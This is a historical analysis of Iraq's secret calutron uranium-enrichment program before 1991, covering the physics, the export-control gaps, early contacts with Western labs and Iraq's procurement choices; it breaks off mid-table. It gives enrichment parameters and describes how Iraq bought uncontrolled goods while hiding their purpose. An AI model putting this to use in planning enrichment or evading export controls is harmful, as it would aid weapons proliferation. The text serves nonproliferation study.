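# Iraq's Calutron Program before 1991 and the Purchases That Raised No Alarm

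## How calutrons work, and why nobody was watching for them

From 1982 until the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq tried in secret to make material for an atomic bomb with calutrons, large electromagnetic machines that sort uranium atoms by weight. American physicists invented the calutron during the Second World War. The United States used it to produce the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, then turned to cheaper methods, and by the 1980s no country with nuclear weapons made bomb material this way. Iraq's nuclear weapons program, under the cover name Petrochemical Project 3 (PC-3), tested the method at Tuwaitha, its main nuclear research site, and then began building two industrial plants, at Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat. Western firms sold the program iron, copper, pumps and power supplies. Outside governments learned what the plants were for only after the war, from a defector and from United Nations inspectors.

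Two of those inspectors, Davis and Kay, described the program in a July 1992 article, *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*. They counted the failure to consider calutrons as a major intelligence error, and blamed national agencies, independent experts and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects civilian nuclear sites. They added that some experts still found the discovery hard to believe after inspectors had begun to piece it together, because the method had always looked so unpromising. Most of the reasons for doubt came from the physics.

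### Why enrichment is the hard step

Making a uranium bomb requires getting the right kind of uranium and building a device that explodes it. *Iraq's Nuclear Weapon Program Profile*, by the Wisconsin Project, an American group that tracks the spread of weapons technology, ranks getting the uranium as the greater challenge, in Iraq as everywhere else.

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, atoms of the same element that differ in weight. Uranium-235 fissions readily and can sustain the chain reaction of a bomb, but it makes up only about 0.7 percent of the mixture. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. The product is low-enriched uranium (LEU) if that share is below 20 percent and highly enriched uranium (HEU) if it is 20 percent or more. Weapons use uranium enriched to about 90 percent.

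Uranium-235 and uranium-238 behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so no simple reaction will separate them. But their weights differ by three units in 238, or 1.26 percent. The Wisconsin Project estimates that 25 kg of highly enriched uranium (HEU) is enough for about one and a half bombs. Natural uranium contains only one atom of uranium-235 for roughly every 138 heavier ones, so it takes some 3.5 metric tons to hold 25 kg of uranium-235.

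The usual enrichment plants work on a gas, uranium hexafluoride. In gaseous diffusion, pumps push the gas through a porous barrier, and the lighter molecules get through a little faster. In a gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning cylinder drives the heavier molecules toward the wall. Either way a single step changes the mixture only slightly, so the plant passes the gas through a long series of identical units, a cascade. Diffusion plants are very large and expensive. Centrifuge plants are small, use comparatively little electricity and hide easily, which is why Erkman, Gsponer and colleagues (2008), in *The origin of Iraq's nuclear weapons program*, rate the centrifuge as possibly the most attractive route for a state that wants one or two bombs a year. (Their report, from a small institute in Geneva, is a polemic: they accuse Western governments of never seriously trying to stop Iraq. Its review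 of calutron technology rests largely on published papers, and a reader can check the physics.)

Calutrons use electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS). They send charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field and collect the two isotopes in different places, without a gas cascade.

### Sorting ions in a magnetic field

The process starts by knocking one electron off each uranium atom, which leaves an ion with a single positive charge *q*. A voltage *V* then accelerates the ions, so that all of them enter the magnetic field with the same energy, *qV*. The heavier ions carry that energy at a slightly lower speed. A magnetic field of strength *B* pushes a moving ion sideways, always at right angles to its path, and a steady sideways push bends a path into a circle. The push is *qvB*, where *v* is the speed. Circular motion at radius *r* requires a force of *mv²/r*, where *m* is the ion's mass.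 Setting the two equal, and putting in the speed that the voltage supplied, gives the radius:

*r* = √(2*mV*/*q*) / *B*

Both isotopes have the same value for every quantity on the right except mass, so the heavier ion follows a wider arc and lands farther from its starting point after half a turn.

Numbers from the Iraqi program illustrate the formula. Davis and Kay give a nominal energy of 35 kilo-electronvolts, which for a singly charged ion means an accelerating voltage of 35,000 volts, and the Wisconsin Project gives a beam radius of 1,200 mm for the machines at Tarmiya. An ion of uranium-238 weighs 3.95 × 10⁻²⁵ kg. With these values, the formula gives a field of 0.346 tesla, almost exactly the 3,500 gauss (0.35 tesla) that Erkman and colleagues report for the wartime American machines. An ordinary electromagnet with an iron core can supply this field. The ions cover the half circle,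 a path of 3.8 meters, in about 22 millionths of a second.

The same formula gives the gap between the isotopes. The radius grows with the square root of the mass, so a mass difference of 1.26 percent changes the radius by only 0.63 percent, or 7.6 mm. The ions land a full diameter from their source, which doubles the gap to about 15 mm. Erkman and colleagues express this gap as the radius times the mass difference, divided by the mass. At Davis and Kay's largest radius of 1,000 mm, which is smaller than the Wisconsin Project's figure, the gap would be 12.6 mm.

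Fifteen millimeters is enough if each beam is narrower than that, but ions leave the source at slightly different angles and arrive spread out. They also repel one another because they carry like charges, so a denser beam tends to widen. An operator can run a low-current beam and collect tiny amounts of very pure isotopes, or run a high-current beam and accept that a good deal of uranium-238 ends up in the wrong pocket. Erkman and colleagues set the boundary between laboratory separators and production machines at a current of about one milliampere, and use the word calutron only for machines above it.

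### Three hundred beams for a year

A calutron sorts atoms in a thin stream of ions. This stream is an electric current, so the current is a direct measure of how much uranium the machine handles. Iraq's designers aimed for 150 milliamperes per ion source, or 9.4 × 10¹⁷ ions per second. At that rate, a full day's beam contains only 32 grams of uranium, of which about 0.23 grams are uranium-235.

At 0.23 grams a day, one source would need about 110,000 days, or three centuries, to collect 25 kg. Collecting that much in a year would take some 300 sources running day and night, assuming every atom of uranium-235 landed in its pocket.

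EMIS is a batch process, so a plant cannot run continuously. Operators have to stop the machine, open it, extract the enriched material and clean out the uranium that has settled everywhere else. Davis and Kay report that the Iraqi designers planned for their sources to be available 55 percent of the time. On that assumption, the plant would need nearly 550 sources instead of 300, before accounting for any loss of material. For a goal of 50 kg a year, Erkman and colleagues estimate a total current of more than 100 amperes and at least 1,000 separators. The arithmetic here gives 90 amperes for 50 kg with no losses, so the two estimates agree.

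A high-current beam also leaves the isotopes less well separated, so one pass enriches natural uranium to only 10 to 20 percent uranium-235, and the product has to go through a second set of machines. For that stage, Erkman and colleagues add about 300 separators, which run at lower current and produce a cleaner separation.

The size of the equipment determines what a country must buy. Each magnet has to fill a space more than two meters across with a steady field, which takes a large mass of iron and long copper windings. Each beam travels in a vacuum chamber that pumps must keep nearly empty, because stray gas scatters the ions. Accelerating a single beam takes 35,000 volts times 0.15 amperes, or about 5 kilowatts. Three hundred beams draw 1.6 megawatts, not counting the power for the magnets and pumps.

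None of these goods is rare. *If Iraq Can Go Nuclear, Any Third-Rate Power Can*, a July 1991 opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, argues that iron cores and copper wire are so common that no one could control their export. The vacuum equipment that strained American industry in 1945 had become routine for makers of semiconductors and optics. The article concedes that precise machining of the magnets remained difficult, though evidently within Iraq's reach. A calutron plant's purchases differ from those of a laboratory or factory mostly in quantity.

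### Oak Ridge, and the word "abandoned"

Ernest Lawrence, a physicist at the University of California, built the first calutron at the end of 1941 from the magnet of an old cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator. The name is short for California University Cyclotron. Lawrence's colleagues had good reason to doubt the method, because one that processes uranium in bulk should be more efficient than one that passes it through an analyzer in small amounts. The American planners expected gaseous diffusion, or plutonium from reactors, to work better. But in mid-1942 no reactor worked yet, and no one knew whether a diffusion plant ever would. On November 5, 1942, General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, froze the calutron design and ordered a plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, under the code name Y-12.

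Y-12 grew to 864 first-stage (alpha) calutrons, arranged in nine ovals known as racetracks, and 288 smaller second-stage (beta) machines. The alpha machines enriched the uranium to about 15 percent, and the beta machines took it to weapons grade. Between January and June 1945, fed partly with uranium that the new diffusion plant had already slightly enriched, the 1,152 machines together produced about 6 kg a month, or 200 grams a day. Erkman and colleagues calculate from this output an average alpha current of about 150 milliamperes, which the Iraqis later set as their target.

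By the middle of 1945 the diffusion plant had shown that it could enrich uranium more cheaply than the calutrons. Soon after the war ended, the American authorities declared the calutrons obsolete and began to close their plant, keeping two of its nine calutron buildings intact. The machines had worked, and had enriched the uranium for a bomb, but Oak Ridge now had a cheaper method. A country with no diffusion plant, and little prospect of buying one, would have had to work out the costs again.

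The United States published the method once it no longer needed it to produce bomb material. Research reports came out between 1949 and 1952, and a more specialized set followed from the end of 1955. Patents on important components were also published. Erkman and colleagues give two reasons for this openness. EMIS shares its principles with mass spectrometers, electron microscopes and particle accelerators, so little about it could be kept secret. It was also the time of Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's program for sharing civilian nuclear technology, and officials believed that no country would ever use EMIS to produce the relatively large amounts of material a weapon needs. The Los Angeles Times writer had a 1958 book that described the equipment, the problems the Americans had met and the ways around them.

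The world then abandoned calutrons for enriching uranium in bulk. The Soviet Union came closest to an exception. In 1949, its first diffusion plant could not enrich uranium beyond 40 percent, so physicists used an experimental electromagnetic machine for a month to bring 400 grams of the product up to weapons grade. The Soviet electromagnetic plant lost its priority once the diffusion plant worked properly, at the end of 1950.

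EMIS remained in use, though, for research and for supplying isotopes. Oak Ridge kept 72 of its beta calutrons in one production building and used them to separate more than 250 isotopes for medicine, industry, science and the military. At a Geneva conference in 1958, Soviet physicists described more than a dozen large separators, the biggest with four chambers inside a single 400-ton magnet. Britain completed a machine much like an American beta calutron in 1950. France built one between 1962 and 1965 that ran at about 150 milliamperes and made isotopes in commercial quantities. China installed four between 1962 and 1980, and uranium was among the first elements they were used to separate. India had a small laboratory separator from 1958, Japan had several, and Israel ran one at around 50 milliamperes to purify tellurium for making a medical isotope of iodine.

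Erkman and colleagues count twelve international EMIS conferences between 1955 and 1992. The one in Sendai, Japan, drew 149 registrants in September 1991, weeks after inspectors had uncovered Iraq's machines. Many people in those years had innocent reasons to buy a large magnet or ask an expert about ion sources.

### What the control lists named

While EMIS was settling into laboratory use, governments were drawing up control lists, which name goods that firms may export only with a government license. The nuclear lists grew out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came into force in 1970. Its third article forbids members to supply other countries with equipment "especially designed or prepared" for making bomb-usable material unless IAEA safeguards apply, meaning that the agency inspects and accounts for the material. The treaty does not define the quoted phrase. According to the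 Zangger Committee's *History*, fifteen supplier states met in Vienna between 1971 and 1974, under the Swiss professor Claude Zangger, to agree on a meaning. The IAEA published the result on September 3, 1974, in *Communication Received from Members Regarding the Export of Nuclear Material* (1974). Suppliers called it the trigger list because exporting anything on it triggers safeguards.

A second group of suppliers adopted stricter guidelines with a similar list. Fifteen governments, including the United States, the Soviet Union, West Germany, France and Britain, announced the guidelines in letters in January 1978, and the IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* (1978) printed them the next month. Item 2.5.1, on enrichment, broadly covers equipment "especially designed or prepared for the separation of isotopes of uranium" and excludes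 only analytical instruments. A finished calutron for uranium plainly fits that description.

The annex that explains the item is narrower. Its examples are diffusion barriers and their housings, centrifuge assemblies, compressors and seals for uranium hexafluoride, and the separating units of two less common gas processes, the jet nozzle and the vortex. The drafters introduced these examples with the word "include", so the list is not exhaustive, and a note elsewhere in the guidelines provides for treating other processes similarly. But an exporter or customs officer who looked up enrichment equipment in the annex would have found seven kinds of item and no magnet, ion source or vacuum chamber for EMIS.

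Later revisions widened the imbalance. In letters that the IAEA circulated in 1984, members of the Zangger Committee cited "considerable changes in nuclear technology" and rewrote the centrifuge entries in much greater detail. They did the same in 1985 for plants that extract plutonium from spent fuel, and in February 1990 for gaseous diffusion. The IAEA's *Communications Received from Members Regarding the Export of Nuclear Material* (1990) consolidated the list that November, two months before the Gulf War air campaign. It gives wall thicknesses and diameters for centrifuge rotors and pore sizes for diffusion barriers, but only a line each for jet nozzle and vortex units, and nothing for EMIS. It does include magnetic mass spectrometers and their ion sources, which work on the same principle as the calutron, but only as instruments for sampling the gas in centrifuge and diffusion plants.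 Suppliers added EMIS equipment to the lists only after 1991.

Adding EMIS to the export control lists in the 1980s might have changed little by itself. The Zangger rules dealt only with countries outside the NPT, and Iraq had joined the treaty. The 1978 guidelines applied to any country without nuclear weapons, but they controlled equipment only if it was specially designed. That would have covered a calutron but not a rough disc of iron, a reel of copper or a stock vacuum pump, and a buyer who did the final machining and assembly at home never had to order the controlled article. The guidelines also exempted technical data available in published books and periodicals, which by then included most of what the Americans had learned at Oak Ridge. Davis and Kay conclude that every material, machine tool, vacuum component and electronic part that EMIS required was uncontrolled and available to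 any research laboratory.

### From control list to indicator list

Goods that are not on a control list can still help reveal a hidden weapons program. Analysts who look for such programs keep what may be called an indicator list, which covers goods and activities that would suggest a program exists. It can be far longer than a control list, because each entry on a control list obliges firms to apply for licenses and officials to judge them. Control list entries therefore have to be precise and leave ordinary trade alone, and no government could license every shipment of copper. An analyst can note, without burdening anyone, that a country with little heavy industry is buying copper, large iron castings and hundreds of vacuum pumps at the same time.

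In practice the two kinds of list tend to converge, because the control list comes first and specialists have already decided what an enrichment plant contains. The control list also affects which sales governments have records of. Ministries keep license applications, and members of the Zangger Committee exchanged confidential annual returns on their exports of listed items to countries outside the treaty, while the invoice for an unlisted pump goes into a company's files. An analyst who works from what governments collect will therefore see a good deal about centrifuge parts and very little about iron. Revisions to the list reinforce this pattern, since committees reopen an entry when a technology advances, and nothing in the 1980s prompted anyone to reconsider a method that the Americans had dropped in 1945.

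The 1990 IAEA text of the trigger list recognizes that the quantity of ordinary goods can reveal a program. It notes that some stationary centrifuge parts are neither hard to make nor made of unusual materials, but that a plant needs so many of them that "quantities can provide an important indication of end use." It makes the same point about diffusion. The point applies at least as strongly to calutrons, which consist almost entirely of such parts, but the list had no calutron entry.

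Intelligence services seldom publish their indicator lists, so the claim that these had come to resemble the control lists is an inference from what analysts missed. The Los Angeles Times commentator made that inference within weeks of the discovery, guessing that analysts had watched for modern ways of making weapons and that American intelligence had perhaps seen the activity in Iraq without recognizing it. Davis and Kay are better placed to judge, because they had examined the equipment and questioned the Iraqi engineers, and they add a technical reason. Experts who thought about EMIS at all judged it by its wartime performance and did not allow for how microprocessors and computer-assisted manufacturing would improve its reliability.

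Erkman and colleagues reject the premise that nobody was watching. Gsponer had concluded as early as 1979 that Iraq was interested in calutrons, and he finds it incredible that Western intelligence services had not. His case shows that an outsider who knew the physics could recognize Iraq's interest when he encountered it, but it is not evidence of what any agency was watching for. Davis and Kay leave open the narrower question of whether purchases of uncontrolled goods, in the quantities an industrial plant requires, should have made the agencies ask what Iraq intended.

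## How Iraq came to choose calutrons, and the first outward signs, 1975-1982

Iraq started buying equipment for its calutrons in 1982. By then, Iraqi scientists had been asking Western laboratories and firms about ion sources and large magnets for several years. An inquiry or a purchase is a procurement signal if an informed observer could have inferred the hidden program from it. Three contacts from the 1970s may have been such signals, and two of them made someone suspicious. Most of what is known about these contacts comes from a former Iraqi weapons scientist and a physicist from Geneva, who described them many years later.

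### Jafar and the tools of particle physics

Jafar Dhia Jafar, the scientific leader of Iraq's nuclear weapons program, trained in Britain as a high-energy physicist. Davis and Kay give his universities as Manchester and Imperial College London. Erkman and colleagues name Birmingham instead of Manchester, and his publications support this. Between 1967 and 1976 he published 12 papers on experiments, first at Birmingham's synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator, and later at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory in Geneva. A calutron consists almost entirely of ion sources, strong magnets, vacuum chambers and high-voltage power supplies, which accelerator laboratories use every day.

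Jafar spent part of 1968 and 1969 at the Nuclear Research Center in Baghdad, and Wikipedia's *Jafar Dhia Jafar* lists him as its acting director for the first half of 1970. Sources disagree on whether he was already working toward a bomb while in Europe. In 1995 Jack Steinberger, a Nobel laureate at CERN, reported that a professor at Imperial who had worked with Jafar thought him excellent and believed he had no military motives or connections at the time. The Geneva physicist André Gsponer asserts in *Iraq's calutrons* (2001) that Jafar took part in the weapons program throughout his years at CERN, and that colleagues knew him to be a high-ranking Iraqi officer. But in 1995 Gsponer had called him simply an officer, and had added that this implied nothing because Iraq required military service.

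Jafar was back in Iraq by June 1975, when a paper on one of his CERN experiments listed his new address as the Nuclear Research Institute in Baghdad. The government was starting to recruit nuclear scientists. By 1979 he was vice chairman of the Iraqi Atomic Energy Commission and dealt with the French over Osirak, the research reactor they were building at Tuwaitha.

### Argonne and the order for ion sources

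Khidhir Hamza, who held several senior posts in the weapons program, is the source for the two earliest contacts. In 1999 the Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS), a research group in Washington, had a contract with the US Department of Energy for a report on how Iraq gathered nuclear information, which Hamza alone was to write. He submitted a draft and gave three interviews, but ISIS found the draft deficient in several ways and the interviews inconsistent, and he did not respond to its comments. ISIS instead delivered a memorandum, *Iraq's Efforts to Acquire Information about Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Related Technologies*, in which Albright and O'Neill (1999) set out what they thought useful in his testimony.

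Some of the problems are visible in the memorandum. In his draft, Hamza wrote that American wartime reports were too general to solve the bottlenecks in the calutron work, but in an interview he credited the same reports with showing Iraq how to ground its high-voltage equipment. He also described material in an American explosives handbook, but ISIS did not find it in what it believed was the same book. Neither problem concerns the two contacts, but Albright and O'Neill quote no second witness to those contacts.

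By Hamza's account, he visited Argonne National Laboratory, a US government laboratory near Chicago, in the mid-1970s. He got in through NEC, an American company from which Iraq hoped to buy an accelerator, and he said he could talk to anybody there. He wanted to know which ion sources could deliver a high current of heavy ions such as uranium. Several scientists told him what to look for and where to buy it. He described the information as unclassified, the sort that people exchange at any conference.

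The visit also helped Iraq prepare a cover story. Physicists had largely finished their work on light nuclei and were moving on to medium and heavy ones, so a customer who asked for a heavy-ion source would not stand out. Iraq later put the accelerator purchase aside because the head of its program doubted that he could manage both an accelerator and the French reactor. Anyone at Argonne who remembered Hamza would have remembered him as a prospective accelerator customer.

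The second contact was a large order for ion sources and accessories that Iraq placed in the late 1970s with a firm called IONEX, ostensibly for a civilian accelerator. The head of the firm knew about the French reactor and Israeli suspicions of a weapons program, and he traveled to Baghdad to check. The physics department of the atomic energy headquarters was too frightened to see him, so he held up the order. Later he found Hamza at a conference in Trieste, Italy, and asked what the equipment was for. Hamza said it was for ion implantation, which drives ions into the surface of a material. The man asked if he could quote Hamza, who said yes. Iraq eventually received the sources.

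If Hamza's story is accurate, the supplier was alert and persistent but had no way to test the answer. Ion sources are indeed used for ion implantation. The supplier was suspicious because of what he had heard about Iraq, and nothing in Hamza's account suggests that he was thinking of calutron enrichment. It is also unclear how far Iraq was considering it. Albright and O'Neill write that Iraq wanted the sources for its EMIS work, but Hamza told them that his answer was true, that "there was no EMIS then" and that the purpose was to gain experience.

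Hamza also said that Iraq collected computer programs for designing magnets during the 1970s. According to him, Jafar returned from CERN in 1974 with the laboratory's whole library of them, Iraq sent other people back for more, and his staff then had to convert the programs from CERN's computers to run on Iraq's IBM machines.

### The magnet at CERN

The third contact took place at CERN in the spring of 1979. Gsponer ran data collection there for NA10, an experiment that measured pairs of short-lived particles called muons. His colleague Klaus Freudenreich, who was in charge of the experiment's magnet, told Gsponer that an Iraqi engineer had come to see him and wanted to know everything about the magnet, down to details of its construction. The engineer said he had been sent by Jafar, who had worked with Freudenreich at CERN a few years before.

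The engineer said that Iraq was thinking of using such a magnet to store energy. This made little sense to the two physicists. A magnet that stores energy needs superconducting coils, because ordinary ones turn the energy into heat, and NA10's coils were ordinary.

Gsponer looked for a better explanation in the shape of the magnet, which was about four meters across and nearly five meters long. Six wedges of iron stood around a central axis like segments of an orange. Each took up 18 degrees of the circle, so the gaps between them made up 70 percent of it. The calutrons at Oak Ridge had stood in ovals, which kept the magnetic field in a closed loop and wasted little steel. Gsponer reasoned that an engineer trying to waste as little steel as possible would arrive at something like the NA10 magnet, with a calutron tank in each of the six gaps. He concluded that the visitor was most probably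 interested in separating isotopes, and that Iraq might already be comparing designs for an industrial plant.

Freudenreich saw nothing remarkable in the visit. In a 1995 interview with the journalist Suren Erkman for the *Journal de Genève*, he said the engineer had received only information that anyone could find in the scientific literature. To his knowledge, the engineer had not seen the engineering drawings or CERN's special manufacturing methods. CERN was also open to visitors of any nationality.

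CERN's physicists reacted angrily to Erkman's article. Steinberger wrote to the newspaper that the magnet was of "no conceivable interest for calutrons" and that Gsponer had invented the connection. He overstated his case on the physics. The field in the gaps of the NA10 magnet weakens in proportion to the distance from the axis, and Erkman and colleagues point to published work on separators with this kind of field and to a Russian machine that uses one. CERN's director general, Christopher Llewellyn Smith, made the more measured objection that Iraq had ended up with a different magnet, so the article had shown no direct link between CERN and the Iraqi bomb and even seemed to show the opposite.

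Gsponer accepts that Iraq would have struggled to build the NA10 design. Its coils cannot be wound separately and slipped into place, so CERN had to build them around the finished steel by welding copper bars. But engineers comparing designs ask about some they later reject, so Iraq's eventual choice is weak evidence of why its engineer came. A more serious weakness in the argument is that Gsponer showed only that a calutron designer could have wanted this magnet. Iraq had recently tried to buy an accelerator and might have had other reasons to ask about magnets, and we cannot tell the real reason from a clumsy explanation.

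The evidence for the episode is uneven. The 1975 paper shows that Jafar and Freudenreich worked together, and Freudenreich confirmed to Erkman that the visit took place. The energy-storage story and Gsponer's reasoning come from his own 1995 report, written sixteen years after the event and four years after the discovery of Iraq's calutrons. His account also expanded over time. The 1995 report describes one engineer and one visit, but in 2001 Gsponer wrote that Iraqi engineers had "repeatedly approached" Freudenreich, and the 2008 preface refers to a few engineers. Hamza's statement that Iraq sent people back to CERN for magnet software gives the story some independent support, though Hamza is himself a problematic witness.

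### A warning without the word Iraq

Gsponer left CERN in 1980 and became the first director of the Geneva International Peace Research Institute, which he had helped to found. He planned to study the military uses of particle accelerators. He wrote a paper for the second conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which was due to open in Geneva that August.

The draft, dated July 16, 1980, opened with a chapter on enrichment. In it, Gsponer argued that technical progress might make EMIS attractive again in special circumstances, since many countries could now obtain the ion sources, vacuum equipment and magnets. A plant would be hard to justify on civilian grounds and very difficult to hide. To illustrate the method's appeal, he wrote that "Iraq recently showed strong interest in the technology of large magnets." He gave no source and did not mention the visit to CERN.

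He showed the draft to several scientists and disarmament researchers, then took the enrichment chapter out. He says he did so because the paper was too long and technical, he was an unknown physicist, and he had no source to cite for a claim that he had discovered by accident. He also feared that naming Iraq might endanger him and his former colleagues, because saboteurs and assassins were attacking Iraq's nuclear suppliers and staff in Europe. The heads of delegation at the conference received the shortened version, which dealt with accelerators and fusion. *Science*, *Technology Review* and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* rejected it, and it appeared only in German and Italian.

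Only readers of a draft therefore saw the warning about Iraq. Erkman wrote in a 1995 newspaper article that Gsponer's conference document mentioned Iraq. That is true of the draft, but Gsponer's own report says that he never named Iraq in a publication before the Gulf War. The draft remained unpublished, so outsiders know its sentence about magnets only because Gsponer later quoted it.

In the following years he kept writing about accelerators and new enrichment methods in general terms. By 1990 he had begun to suspect that he had exaggerated the matter. He learned from a July 1991 article in *New Scientist* that Iraq had built calutrons, and later argued that Western governments must have known all along.

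Specialists in the United States had reached a similar conclusion from the technical side in the late 1970s. Their unpublished studies, which Gsponer came across only in 1996, found that a country could secretly use calutrons to turn LEU into HEU, and that the technology for this was mature. Nothing published shows that anyone before the war connected these findings with the possible user Gsponer had noticed.

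### Osirak

The violence that worried Gsponer was aimed at Iraq's reactor program. In April 1979, two days before two reactor cores were to leave for Iraq, Israeli agents blew them up in a warehouse near Toulon. In June 1980 someone killed an Egyptian chemist whom Iraq had hired to work on spent fuel, and that August a bomb went off at the office of an Italian supplier. On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor. The Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy* describes near-universal condemnation of the attack.

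Iraq's purpose for the reactor is still disputed, and Davis and Kay could not establish it. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, argues that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium and doubts that its loss delayed an Iraqi bomb by much.

The bombing cost Iraq $750 million in hard currency. Jafar told the inspectors in 1991 that the government then moved from reactors to enrichment because the investment would leave the country with trained people and with industry useful for other purposes. He complained that the world had neither punished Israel nor compensated Iraq, and insisted that Iraq had followed every safeguard rule at Osirak.

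In a later manuscript about the program, Jafar described how the attack shaped its plans. Iraq planned to build the production plants at new sites where the terrain gave some protection from air strikes, and far enough apart that an enemy would need immense forces to hit them all at once.

### Choosing among the routes

According to the manuscript, the Iraqis spent part of the second half of 1981 comparing EMIS, gaseous diffusion and the centrifuge, the three enrichment methods that other countries had proved in practice. By the end of the year they had chosen EMIS as their main option. Jafar wrote the relevant pages, which Erkman and colleagues print, more than two decades after the events.

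He judged that Iraq could design and make prototype calutrons with its existing resources and skills. The open literature described the method reasonably well, and two stages would be enough to reach HEU. But the components were heavy, the chemistry was intricate, and the method was uneconomical for large output. Diffusion required about 3,500 stages and a porous barrier that Iraq would have to invent from basic principles, with no guarantee of success. The centrifuge was even more advanced and would require more than one invention.

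Two other enrichment methods remained experimental. Davis and Kay found that Iraq had explored the physics of laser separation and had tested chemical enrichment on milligram quantities. The chemical work involved a French solvent process that was supposed to be hard to misuse for weapons. Inspectors could not determine how far the chemical work had gone because the Iraqis had destroyed the laboratory building.

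Iraq would also need imports, and what a seller or customs officer might notice depended on the enrichment method. The suppliers' 1978 list covered the main parts of diffusion and centrifuge plants. Jafar wrote that Iraq could not easily buy or make the compressors needed for diffusion. Calutron parts were easier to get. *EMIS Procurement*, in Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks, a website that ISIS published in 2003, gives the absence of these parts from the control lists as one reason for the choice. The 1978 list had no entries for laser or chemical equipment either, so being unlisted was not enough to recommend a method. EMIS, however, was the only unlisted method that had already produced material for a bomb.

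A calutron plant is very difficult to hide, as Gsponer had pointed out in his 1980 draft, and a centrifuge plant is not. But a buyer could order most calutron parts as ordinary industrial goods. Diffusion required an enormous plant and specialized purchases, both of which were conspicuous. The Iraqis told inspectors that they had decided against diffusion partly because they did not think they could buy what they needed without attracting unwanted international attention. This suggests that Iraq worried more about foreigners noticing its purchases than about them noticing its plants.

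Iraq decided against diffusion late, though. Jafar's 1981 strategy kept it as a parallel option, with a cascade that would produce about 5 metric tons a year of uranium enriched to only 3 or 4 percent, as feed for the calutrons. A calutron's beam carries a fixed number of atoms per second, and uranium at 3.5 percent contains five times as much uranium-235 as natural uranium, so Jafar expected the enriched feed to raise the calutrons' output fivefold from a planned 15 kg a year. Iraq was still evaluating diffusion in 1987 and 1988. The centrifuge also grew into a major effort of its own.

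Local conditions and personal experience also favored EMIS. Iraq had cheap electricity, including large hydroelectric capacity that stood idle much of the time. Jafar, who recommended the method, had gained experience with magnets and accelerators in Europe, which Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks cites as part of his motive.

Work on EMIS began at Tuwaitha in 1982. That year Jafar asked to borrow separated isotopes from Oak Ridge, where some of the wartime calutrons still ran, for an experiment on the nuclei of rare-earth elements. Richard Wilson, a Harvard physicist who had visited Iraq, carried the request to the US Department of Energy. He thought the isotopes were useless for a bomb, and suggested that an American scientist could accompany them and report to any intelligence agency he liked. According to Wilson, officials refused because none of them wanted to appear to help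 Iraq. Gsponer suspects that Jafar was trying to open a channel to the calutron specialists at Oak Ridge. The timing is suggestive, but the request has no other link to the secret program.

### When the program began

The Iraqi officials whom Davis and Kay questioned traced the secret program to the bombing of Osirak. Erkman and colleagues find this implausible. They argue that any country seeking a bomb studies every route from the start, and that the engineer at CERN could not have known to ask about such an unusual magnet without a good deal of prior theoretical work.

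Jafar and Gsponer each had a reason to prefer his own date. Jafar's complaint against Israel was stronger if Iraq had been innocent in June 1981, while the value of Gsponer's discovery depends on the program having started early. Hamza supports both sides, since he described collecting magnet programs in the 1970s but also said EMIS did not yet exist when Iraq ordered the ion sources.

Later scholarship mostly favors the Iraqi version. Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* uses new Iraqi sources and concludes that the attack triggered a covert weapons program where none had existed, and forced Iraq onto a harder technical route. A commentary from CNAS (2012), an American policy institute, quotes her calling Iraq's pursuit of a nuclear weapons capability on the eve of the attack "directionless and disorganized." The commentary adds that Saddam Hussein already thought in the late 1970s that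 Iraq should have nuclear weapons at some point, and hoped that Osirak would help.

These findings are consistent with the earlier contacts. Jafar and a few colleagues could have studied magnets and ion sources for years without an order to build anything, and that head start would help explain how Iraq settled on EMIS within months of the bombing. No account cites an Iraqi document from before June 1981 that orders or pays for a calutron. Most likely, interest came first and the program followed in late 1981. In that case, Gsponer and the head of IONEX had noticed real preparations, but an intelligence agency that followed up their suspicions in 1979 would have found no calutron plant, and perhaps no decision to build one.

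## What Iraq bought, from whom and under what cover, 1982-1990

When Iraq began buying for its calutrons in 1982, it could make very few of the parts, and none in the numbers a production plant needs. Many of the parts are very large or have no use outside a separator. The program therefore planned to make most of the major parts in Iraq and import what it needed to make them. That meant lathes for large pieces of iron, computer-controlled milling machines for small ones, presses, furnaces, welding gear, test instruments, and equipment for processing chemicals and purifying water. If an Iraqi workshop fell behind, the program could order the part abroad. Export controls did not cover the calutron goods, but according to Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks, Jafar and his colleagues still took care to hide their purpose from sellers.

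Much of this history comes from Iraqi officials, who did not give it willingly. In its report on the eighth inspection, in November 1991, the IAEA (1991) stated that Iraq had removed most of its purchasing records and presumably destroyed them. The Iraqis had also removed manufacturers' name tags and serial numbers from the equipment. Inspectors had found a maker's details on one piece during the seventh inspection, but someone had painted over the details by the time the inspectors returned a few weeks later. Iraq handed over its information on suppliers only in October 1993, according to a later IAEA report. Albright (2001), in *Preventing Illegal Exports*, describes how the IAEA Action Team, which inspected and dismantled the program, systematically checked Iraq's purchasing data against the records of suppliers, trade authorities and intelligence agencies.

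Records of that kind can confirm a tonnage or a delivery, but there is only the officials' word for what the Iraqis feared and why they bought one part and copied another. The checking was also uneven. By late 1991 the inspectors knew who had made large quantities of the general-purpose equipment at the nuclear sites, but they planned to pursue only the makers who also seemed to have provided specific services there.

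Most of the figures below come from *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks*. The second column shows what Tarmiya, the first production plant, needed for its planned 70 R120 separators to make LEU and 20 R60 separators to enrich it to HEU.

| Item | Tarmiya's need | Imports | Supplier countries | Stated purpose | Suspicion or worry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft iron | About 10,000 tonnes | Over 5,600 tonnes, of which 3,600 for Tarmiya | Six firms in Europe | Not recorded | None recorded |
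| Hollow copper conductor | Slightly more than 540 tonnes | About 800 tonnes, of which about 540 for R120 and R60 separators | Finland | Not recorded | Worried the Iraqis; none apparent at the supplier |
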